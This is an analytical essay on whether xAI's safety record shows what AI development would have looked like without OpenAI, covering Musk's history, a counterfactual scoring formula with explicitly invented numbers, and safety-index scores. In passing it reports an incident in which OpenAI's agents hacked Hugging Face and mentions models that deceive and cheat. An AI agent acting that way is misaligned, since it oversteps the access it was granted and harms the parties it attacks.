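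The strongest support comes from a message Musk wrote in November 2018, nine months after leaving OpenAI. He told Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead." He thought Tesla could afford to build hardware with "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest." He had no obvious reason to mislead Newell, so he probably meant Tesla to compete with Google.

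Musk's plans for AI at Tesla show what he intended after two years of involvement with OpenAI, which is weaker evidence of what he would have done without it. Most of the people he wanted were at OpenAI, and Karpathy had come from there. He turned to Tesla because he had lost an argument about control and thought OpenAI was falling behind. He had also learned from OpenAI's researchers how much computing power a serious lab would need. Without OpenAI, he would still have feared Google and run a car company that needed AI, but he would have had no existing team to recruit from.

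### What Tesla built instead

Tesla never became a general AI lab. After 2018, its AI work was mainly on self-driving cars and later on Optimus, a humanoid robot. It also built Dojo, a supercomputer for training AI on video. When news of xAI broke in April 2023, Electrek (2023), a news site about electric vehicles, called it "confusing" that Musk would start a new AI company. He had said that Tesla had the strongest AI team in the world and would play a role in developing AGI.

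A shortage of engineers does not explain this. In April 2024, Musk said Tesla's AI and autonomy team had more than 200 engineers (Fortune, 2024), while OpenAI had 99 employees in 2017. Tesla had its engineers work on cars and robots.

Musk could reply that cars and robots are a path to AGI. He told Isaacson that a full AGI would have to handle the physical world as well as language, and that Tesla was far ahead on the physical side. In March 2026 he posted that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI. But at the trial weeks later he testified that Tesla was not currently working on it, according to Robertson, who covered the case for The Verge. That answer suited his case, as did playing down xAI's rivalry with OpenAI. Even if cars and robots are a path to AGI, Tesla's work bore little resemblance to the lab that Zilis had sketched.

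The plan to hire from OpenAI also seems to have brought in few people. Musk testified that he did not think he had seriously recruited anyone from OpenAI for Tesla except Karpathy, and that Karpathy had already said he was leaving. Musk's 2017 remark about the OpenAI guys wanting to kill him makes it a little hard to believe that Karpathy had already said so.

Musk also faced practical obstacles. Tesla was struggling to increase production of its Model 3 car in late 2017, and Zilis told OpenAI's founders that Musk needed time for that. In February 2018 she wrote to Musk's chief of staff that the researchers Musk wanted thought he was "an incredible human being" but "really hasn't done his homework" on AI, which made them worried about working with him.

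### A backup that never had to run

In what philosophers call pre-emption, one cause acts first and a backup that would have had the same effect never acts. Suppose a hospital runs on the public power supply and keeps a backup generator. If the public supply had failed, the generator might have kept the lights on. Nobody can tell whether the generator works from the fact that it has never run, so someone would have to check the fuel or wait for a power cut to find out.

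OpenAI may have kept Musk from founding a lab of his own. From December 2015 he had a place to send his money and the researchers he met, so the fact that he did not found a second lab in 2016 is weak evidence of what he would have done without OpenAI. His dealings with DeepMind show that he had the motive and was willing to spend money, but not that he would have hired a team and run it.

When Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he believed that it would fail and that nobody else was likely to stop Google. He also told Newell that he had a company with cash flow of billions of dollars a year. If he had held off from starting a lab only because OpenAI was already working to stop Google, he should have started one around then. Pre-emption does not explain why he took another five years, because he no longer thought OpenAI was filling that role.

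This test is flawed because OpenAI still existed after Musk left it and still employed people he wanted, such as Ilya Sutskever. In a world without OpenAI, they could not have turned Tesla down to stay there. Musk might also have acted sooner if he had not spent two years on a project that ended in a quarrel. Even so, his behavior after 2018 is probably a better guide than the plans he made that winter, because he was free to choose what to build and chose cars and robots.

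### A lab from about 2016

Musk might have started a lab in about 2016, either inside Tesla or as a separate company. Besides the DeepMind bid, the best evidence for this is his enthusiasm once he had agreed to back OpenAI. In November 2015 he suggested calling it Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." He offered it Tesla's sensor data and as much of his time as would be useful, even at the expense of Tesla and SpaceX. He wrote that "action should follow belief" if AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence.

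Neuralink is further evidence, because it shows that Musk could respond to his fear of AI by starting a company even when OpenAI was already running. He founded Neuralink partly because he thought AI would be safer if people could connect their brains directly to computers. By July 2016 he was reserving space for it in OpenAI's building.

Musk would have needed to recruit researchers, which he could be good at. He has called hiring Sutskever in 2015 "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful," as Mollman (2023) reported. Sutskever was at Google and changed his mind several times about leaving. Musk said in a deposition that Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, did everything they could to keep him, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

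But Sutskever was joining a nonprofit with an unusual mission. Musk's draft of OpenAI's announcement admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers and said "we believe the goal and the structure are right." He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Tesla could have offered valuable shares but not that structure. Its lab would more likely have been a few researchers like Karpathy, who were happy to work on self-driving cars, and a larger group of Tesla engineers.

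Musk would almost certainly have said that the lab's purpose was safety. In April 2016, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer, he described OpenAI's goal as "developing safe AGI." Brockman's testimony about the 2018 farewell meeting is the main evidence against a safety aim, but it is open to doubt.

Musk's idea of safety might not have reassured other people. In January 2016 Hassabis complained to Musk that Musk, Altman and others were praising open-source AI, an approach Hassabis called "actually very dangerous." The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the exchange.

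The biggest problem with this alternative history is Musk's lack of time. In July 2016 he wrote that he had "very little bandwidth to think about the company," meaning OpenAI, which other people were running for him. Running a lab himself would have taken much more time. He would also have had to decide to build one in 2016 without Altman's prompting, and he did not build one in 2018 even with a list of nine plans.

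### A critic and funder

Musk might also have gone on warning about AI and paying other people to make it safer, which is roughly what he was doing just before Altman wrote to him. In 2015 he made his gift to the Future of Life Institute, and he later attended its private conference at Asilomar in California. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reports that Hassabis, Facebook's AI chief Yann LeCun and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also attended.

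Musk would have given the money to academics and nonprofits, so he would not have needed a staff of his own. Their stated aim would have been safety, since that was the reason for the grants. He might also have backed another small lab, as he had backed DeepMind. Even at OpenAI, he spent much of his time as a funder. In November 2015 he wrote that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement," which he expected to shock many people, and in early 2016 he agreed to give $20 million a year for three years.

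His friendship with Page would have made this role easier to keep. Musk said in his deposition that Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever chose OpenAI, and still wasn't speaking to him a decade later. Without OpenAI, the two might have gone on arguing about AI, and Musk might have kept hoping to change Google from within.

By 2015, though, he had little reason for that hope. The safety council had met once, and he did not expect Obama to act. When Zilis urged him in 2018 to find a way to slow Hassabis down, he replied that he doubted he could "in a meaningful way." Someone who thinks persuasion has failed and the danger is growing will eventually want to try something else, especially if he already runs several companies. In reality, Musk tried OpenAI next, so it is impossible to know how long his patience would have lasted without it.

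Musk's alarm about DeepMind may also have been excessive. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, called most of what OpenAI's founders wrote about DeepMind "absolute rubbish" and said its staff were "simply scientists," according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). De Freitas was defending his former colleagues, but he may well be right. Still, Musk acted on what he believed, and nobody at DeepMind had managed to reassure him.

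### A late answer to Google

The best-supported scenario is that Musk would have waited for years and then started a lab in response to Google, because this is closest to what he did after 2018. He talked about competing with Google and worked on AI for particular products, but he founded a general lab only after ChatGPT had shown there was a market for one.

Without OpenAI, Google would have been the company most likely to show Musk that market. A research breakthrough might not have been enough to make him start a lab. He seems to have needed to see a product that millions of people were using. In December 2018, he wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis and linked to an article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess and other games. He was plainly alarmed, but he did not start a lab then.

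Most of the staff would have come from Google and DeepMind, as most of xAI's founding researchers did. Sutskever might still have been at Google, and could have become either Musk's best recruit or one of his competitors. By then the researchers would have had less reason to object to working for a company, because Musk could have offered them a new one devoted to AI rather than a job at a carmaker.

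Musk would probably have presented this lab as the safe alternative to Google, since he thought Page did not take the danger seriously. He might also have pitched it as truth-seeking if Google's chatbot had refused the same sorts of questions as ChatGPT did. As with xAI, he would have been free to make it an ordinary for-profit company.

The main objection is that opposition to OpenAI was Musk's strongest motive in 2023. Without OpenAI, he would have had no lost charity to complain about and no former partners to outdo, so his fear of Google would have had to be enough. That fear led him to try to stop DeepMind's sale to Google in 2013, but it did not lead him to build a general AI lab from 2018 to 2022.

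It still seems more likely than not that Musk would have built a frontier lab eventually, because Google, the company he had feared for a decade, would have had a popular chatbot. But he might have started later than 2023. Google was in no hurry to release LaMDA widely before ChatGPT forced it to compete, and without that pressure it could have waited longer.

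## Can xAI's conduct show what would have happened without OpenAI?

xAI's conduct reveals very little about a world without OpenAI. Google would probably have led the field in that world, and any lab that Musk founded would have come later and faced different competitors. OpenAI's safety record is much better than xAI's, but nobody can work out from that gap alone how much OpenAI improved on whatever would have replaced it.

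### The case for the comparison

The ideal way to measure the effect of OpenAI's attitude to safety would be to build a second lab that differed only in that attitude, then compare how the two behaved. xAI comes closer to this than one might expect. It shared a founder with OpenAI, drew researchers from the same few companies, had a large supply of Nvidia's chips and sold a chatbot to the same public. But it adopted safety policies later than its rivals, released major models without safety reports and left a harmful image tool running for weeks. A defender of OpenAI can argue that if the people, the chips and the market were all similar, the difference in attitude must explain the difference in conduct.

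xAI's late start makes this argument stronger. When xAI drafted its first safety framework in February 2025, it could copy the policies of three rivals. Being careful was therefore cheaper for xAI than it had been for them, and xAI still did less. A lab with nobody to copy might have done less again, in which case the gap between OpenAI and xAI understates what OpenAI has contributed.

Researchers at competing labs made part of this comparison in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish model cards, according to Futurism. He joked that even DeepSeek's R1 model "at least sometimes requires jailbreak," meaning that users sometimes have to trick it to get past its safeguards. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless,"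 according to Fortune (2025), but admitted that Google and OpenAI had issues of their own.

Barak and Marks both worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check that xAI had published no card. Their examples help OpenAI's defenders less than they seem to. Meta and DeepSeek were not founded to make AI safe. If they publish safety reports anyway, xAI was careless even for an ordinary lab, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary lab would have behaved in OpenAI's place. But Meta and DeepSeek may have picked up the habit from safety-motivated labs, and they might publish less in a world without those labs.

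Neither researcher claimed to know what would have happened without OpenAI. The leaders of AI companies come closer to making that claim. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote that each American company believes it must be the first to build AI that can improve itself, "claiming that they are the only ones who will deploy it morally" (Bengio, 2026). At most one company can be right about that. Altman made much the same argument about Google in 2015.

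OpenAI's lawyers had a narrower use for xAI's record, which was to make the jury doubt Musk's motives. They did not have to show what a world without OpenAI would have looked like, and the judge was unlikely to let them try. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk tried and failed to keep the record out of the trial, and says this damaged his reputation as a "supposed AI savior."

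### Objections from Bengio and Benton

Bengio rejects the companies' argument. He thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China. If he is right, OpenAI could be safer than every rival and still not be safe enough.

He also doubts that the race was inevitable. In 2015 Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so the only question was who should do it first. But in the autumn of 2026 he told the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio agreed, but complained that the heads of the big labs were not acting like "leaders who truly believe they have a choice." If people can still choose to slow down in 2026, they could probably have done so more easily in 2015, when far less money was at stake. Without OpenAI, the field might then have moved more slowly, with no other lab taking its place.

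This argument is only partly convincing. Google showed no sign of wanting to stop in 2015, and Musk had already tried to persuade it. Bengio also has an interest in the matter, because he was asking researchers to leave the frontier labs and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety." He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as serious as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. If so, some of the difference between any two labs' safety records is also luck, especially when one lab is only three years old.

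If competitors make a lab less careful, as Benton suggests, OpenAI's founders may have made Google less careful by giving it one. Google was in no hurry to release a chatbot widely until ChatGPT appeared. A lab that is far ahead can delay a release without losing its lead, and two companies can agree on a limit more easily than five.

On the other hand, a company without serious rivals has nobody to embarrass it as Barak and Marks embarrassed xAI. If OpenAI's founders had not talked so much about the dangers of AI, fewer people might have worried about it. The engineers who built powerful models might then have treated deception and cheating as ordinary bugs, to fix when customers complained.

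These effects would have determined how the lab in OpenAI's place behaved, but it is hard to say which would have been larger, and nobody can measure them by studying xAI.

### A formula for the error

Suppose someone could score each lab from 0 to 100 on how safely it behaves, with higher scores for safer conduct. Four scores would matter:

- A is OpenAI's actual score.
- X is xAI's actual score.
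- X0 is the score xAI would have had if OpenAI had never existed.
- R is the score of whichever lab would have taken OpenAI's place.

Comparing OpenAI with xAI gives A − X. But the improvement that OpenAI made on its replacement is A − R. The comparison is therefore wrong by the difference between these two amounts:

(A − X) − (A − R) = R − X

If R is higher than X, the comparison flatters OpenAI, and if R is lower, it gives OpenAI too little credit. Adding and subtracting X0 splits the error into two parts:

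R − X = (R − X0) + (X0 − X)

R − X0 is the error from picking the wrong firm. Even without OpenAI's influence, xAI might have behaved differently from the lab that would have taken OpenAI's place. X0 − X is the contamination, the number of points xAI lost because OpenAI existed. It is negative if OpenAI made xAI behave better.

The scores in this table are all invented, with A at 60 and X at 30 in every row.

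| Case | R | X0 | Wrong firm (R − X0) | Contamination (X0 − X) | Total error (R − X) | Apparent gain (A − X) | Real gain (A − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made xAI worse | 45 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| OpenAI made xAI better | 20 | 15 | 5 | −15 | −10 | 30 | 40 |
| The two errors cancel | 30 | 50 | −20 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

OpenAI could have made xAI worse in several ways. Perhaps Musk gave Grok fewer restrictions because ChatGPT had so many, or skipped safety reports because he was trying to catch up. As a hypothetical example, OpenAI scores 60 and xAI scores 30, but without OpenAI, Musk's lab would have scored 40 and OpenAI's replacement 45. Using xAI to stand in for that replacement would make OpenAI look 30 points better than its replacement, when the difference is only 15.

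OpenAI could also have made xAI better. xAI copied safety policies from its rivals, had to obey laws that grew out of those policies, and may have learned some caution from ChatGPT's answers. If xAI would have scored only 15 without these influences, and OpenAI's replacement would have scored 20, the gain from having OpenAI is 40, more than its defenders claim.

In the last row, OpenAI made xAI much worse than it would have been without that influence. OpenAI's replacement would have been worse than an uninfluenced xAI by the same amount, so the comparison gives the right answer only because the two differences happen to be equal.

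OpenAI's score doesn't change across the three rows, and neither does xAI's, so studying those two labs more closely could not show which row is true. Better tests would give more precise values for A and X but no information about R or X0.

Other labs' influence probably improved some of xAI's conduct and worsened some. Their example, and the laws that followed it, almost certainly improved xAI's written policies, but Musk's wish to offer something unlike ChatGPT probably made Grok less careful, at least about offensive content. A single score that combines these effects depends on how much weight each one gets.

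If Musk would never have founded a lab in a world without OpenAI, X0 has no value, because there would be no conduct to score. R − X may still have a value, since the replacement lab and the real xAI would both have scores, but it could not be split into a part due to the wrong firm and a part due to contamination.

This is a serious possibility, since Musk might have started well after 2023. If he would have founded his lab only in 2028, X0 would have no value today. R would have no value either if no lab had taken OpenAI's place. The choice would then be between OpenAI and a smaller field, which depends on how many labs there are and how fast they move, and conduct scores don't measure either.

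### An example with real scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) provides the closest thing to real values for A and X. OpenAI scored 2.28 and xAI scored 0.65, so OpenAI's apparent gain is 1.63.

But Google seems much more likely than a Musk company to have taken OpenAI's place, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01. If Google would have behaved the same way without OpenAI, R is 2.01 and the real gain is 0.27, about a sixth of the apparent gain.

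That estimate isn't reliable either, because OpenAI has influenced Google too. Google might have written weaker safety policies without other labs' example, but it might also have waited longer to release chatbots, so its present score could be higher or lower than R. It is still a better guess at R than xAI's score, because Google was already a leading AI company when Altman proposed OpenAI as an alternative to it.

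The apparent gain is also unstable. It was only 0.87 in the institute's index a year earlier. Nothing that happened in that year can have made founding OpenAI in 2015 almost twice as good an idea, but anyone who used xAI as the baseline would have to conclude that something did.

Other evidence about Google is mixed. Axios reported that Hassabis was focused more on using AI to cure diseases and make scientific discoveries. A field led by him might have put more effort into science and less into chatbots. But in 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose." The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for wanting limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Google may have agreed because its competitors already had, in which case this agreement too is partly a result of the race that OpenAI joined.

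### Counting xAI twice

If OpenAI caused xAI to exist, everything xAI has done is among the effects of founding OpenAI. Those effects then include the Hitler posts and the sexual images of real people, along with ChatGPT's benefits and harms. In that case, xAI can't represent a world without OpenAI, because xAI would not exist in that world.

Using xAI's conduct as the baseline for a world without OpenAI gives an absurd result. The worse xAI behaves, the better OpenAI looks by comparison, even though OpenAI helped bring xAI about.

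The same rule applies to OpenAI's good effects. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which ranks first in the safety index. If critics count xAI against OpenAI, they should count Anthropic in OpenAI's favor, at least to the extent that Anthropic has made AI safer. Bengio and Benton would probably answer that another frontier lab makes the race worse even if it is the most careful one. But critics can't leave Anthropic out just because including it improves OpenAI's record.

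This section is about what would have been different without OpenAI, which is a separate question from who did wrong. Musk is to blame for xAI's conduct in a way that OpenAI is not. Nobody at OpenAI told xAI to leave its image tool on.

OpenAI was also only a partial cause of xAI. If Musk would have founded the lab in 2027 anyway, OpenAI is responsible for a few extra years of xAI rather than for the whole company. The earlier start may even have made some of the later damage less likely, because people learned from early failures while the models were still fairly weak. But that is a guess about another unobserved world, and xAI's record can't confirm it.

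### A lab with the same stated motive

Musk says he founded xAI to make AI safer. The definition of a safety-motivated lab used for OpenAI considers only the founders' stated reasons, so xAI meets it too. The argument from rivals is meant to compare OpenAI with a lab that has no concern for safety, but the founders of both labs said they were worried about AI.

Musk told the jury that people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns" (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). In September 2026, he and Altman supported a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow down the most advanced AI development (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Musk said on a podcast that "the danger of AI is very significant at this point." He added that when many people at Anthropic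 and OpenAI warn that their own models are very dangerous, "I think we should believe them."

*Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) includes the podcast remarks and calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless." Musk gave up little by supporting them, and xAI would have gained if its stronger competitors had slowed down, as it would have from the pause he asked for in 2023. But he has been giving similar warnings since before OpenAI existed, so he probably believes at least some of what he says.

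OpenAI disputes Musk's sincerity and says he did not prioritize safety while he was there, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*. At trial, Savitt suggested that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. He also asked whether anyone except Musk had ever said that his 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety.

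Bloomberg reported that when Savitt asked Musk whether xAI shared the safety risk he saw in for-profit AI companies, Musk said yes. Savitt also asked about OpenAI's "safety card," and Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" Ars Technica thought this looked disingenuous, since xAI publishes such documents itself. Musk may simply have been confused, because "safety card" is only an informal name, but someone who followed his company's safety work closely would probably have guessed what Savitt meant.

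OpenAI's defenders could respond that Musk only claims to care about safety, so xAI is a fair example of a lab that doesn't care about it. But much of the evidence that he doesn't care is xAI's poor conduct. If people judge whether labs care about safety by how they behave, they will always find that the labs that care behave better. To avoid this circularity, they would need evidence of each founder's motives from before the lab had a record. There is fairly good evidence of this kind that Musk did care, because before OpenAI existed he had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind and had paid for safety research.

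It makes more sense to accept that both sets of founders were worried about AI, and that worry is not enough to make a lab act responsibly. If so, critics can't explain xAI's record by its stated purpose, and OpenAI can't cite its own stated purpose as a reason to trust it.

### One founder's temperament

Musk's personality may explain much of xAI's record. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that people who had worked closely with Musk and Altman testified that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development. Former members of OpenAI's board criticized Altman's honesty. The witnesses who criticized Musk knew him mainly from his time with OpenAI, so their testimony is only indirect evidence of how he runs xAI.

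Musk's control of xAI makes his personality matter more than it would at most companies. Grok 4 sometimes looked up his opinions, and the safety index's reviewers found nobody clearly in charge of safety, so one impatient or stubborn person can have a large effect. A different founder with the same chips, investors and market might have switched the image tool off on the first day.

Other differences between the labs are just as hard to separate from attitude. xAI is younger than OpenAI, and no nonprofit controls it. It also put its chatbot, Grok, on a social network, which made Grok's mistakes far more public. Comparing only two companies can't show how much each difference contributed.

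If Musk would have founded a lab even without OpenAI, he would have brought the same temper and taste for provocation to it. That is a reason to expect X0 to be fairly close to X, and to worry less about contamination. But his influence on xAI makes the wrong-firm error more worrying, because he would not have been running Google. The more xAI's record depends on Musk, the less it can indicate about a lab led by anyone else.

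The comparison would work quite well if Musk's own lab had taken OpenAI's place, because R and X0 would then be the same and the wrong-firm error would be zero. But he would have had to start the lab much earlier than he probably would have, and then overtake Google.

### A careless lab can still reach the frontier

Despite all these problems, xAI's conduct does show that a well-funded lab can reach the frontier with weak safety practices. This refutes the claim that the market would stop such a lab because customers would avoid it, investors would refuse to fund it and talented researchers would not work there.

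Fortune reported that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index listed Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 as new frontier systems with major gains in capability. Despite the missing safety report and the Hitler posts of July 2025, investors valued xAI more highly six months later, and Anthropic and Google rented its computers.

OpenAI's influence on xAI does not weaken this conclusion, because it is about the actual market, which includes OpenAI. A single example, even an unusual one, is enough to show that something is possible.

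xAI's record does not show that the market ignores safety. Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and a careless lab with a less famous founder might have run out of money. xAI also reached the frontier after other labs, with help from their people and outputs. A lab that took OpenAI's place might have had to get there first, and it is harder to tell whether a careless lab could have done that.

xAI's success is a reason not to rule out low values of R, because customers and investors would not necessarily have stopped a careless lab from replacing OpenAI. This only makes a bad replacement possible, and its likelihood depends on the people who would have run it, most of whom probably worked at Google.

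### Evidence that would narrow the range

xAI's internal messages would be the most direct evidence for X0. If employees wrote in July 2025 that they had no time for a safety report because they had to catch up with OpenAI, then X0 is probably higher than X. If they wrote that they were drafting a safety framework only because they had promised one in Seoul and their rivals already had theirs, X0 is probably lower. The lawsuits that are still going on between Musk's companies and OpenAI could bring some of these messages out, though each side will again choose the ones it likes.

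Musk's older companies, Tesla and SpaceX, existed before OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot have influenced how he treated engineers' warnings and regulators' demands there before December 2015. A careful study of those years would give a better idea of how he would have run an AI lab on his own than xAI's conduct does. However, cars and rockets differ from chatbots, and regulators watched them more closely than anyone watched chatbots in 2023.

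The most valuable records for estimating R are Google's from 2021 and 2022, when it had LaMDA but did not release it widely. If Google's managers mainly feared that the model would hurt people, the company would probably have stayed fairly careful without OpenAI, and R would be high. If they mainly feared damaging the search business, their caution might have ended as soon as they found a way to make money from a chatbot.

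Google's behavior before OpenAI existed was also free of OpenAI's influence, but there is little to study beyond the safety council that met once. Google's models could do very little then.

A slowdown would provide newer evidence. If the leading labs acted on the call for one that Altman and Musk supported in September 2026, outsiders could see whether Google tested its models more thoroughly when it had less reason to hurry. A large improvement in testing would suggest that competition had been lowering Google's score, and that R was higher than Google's present conduct implies.
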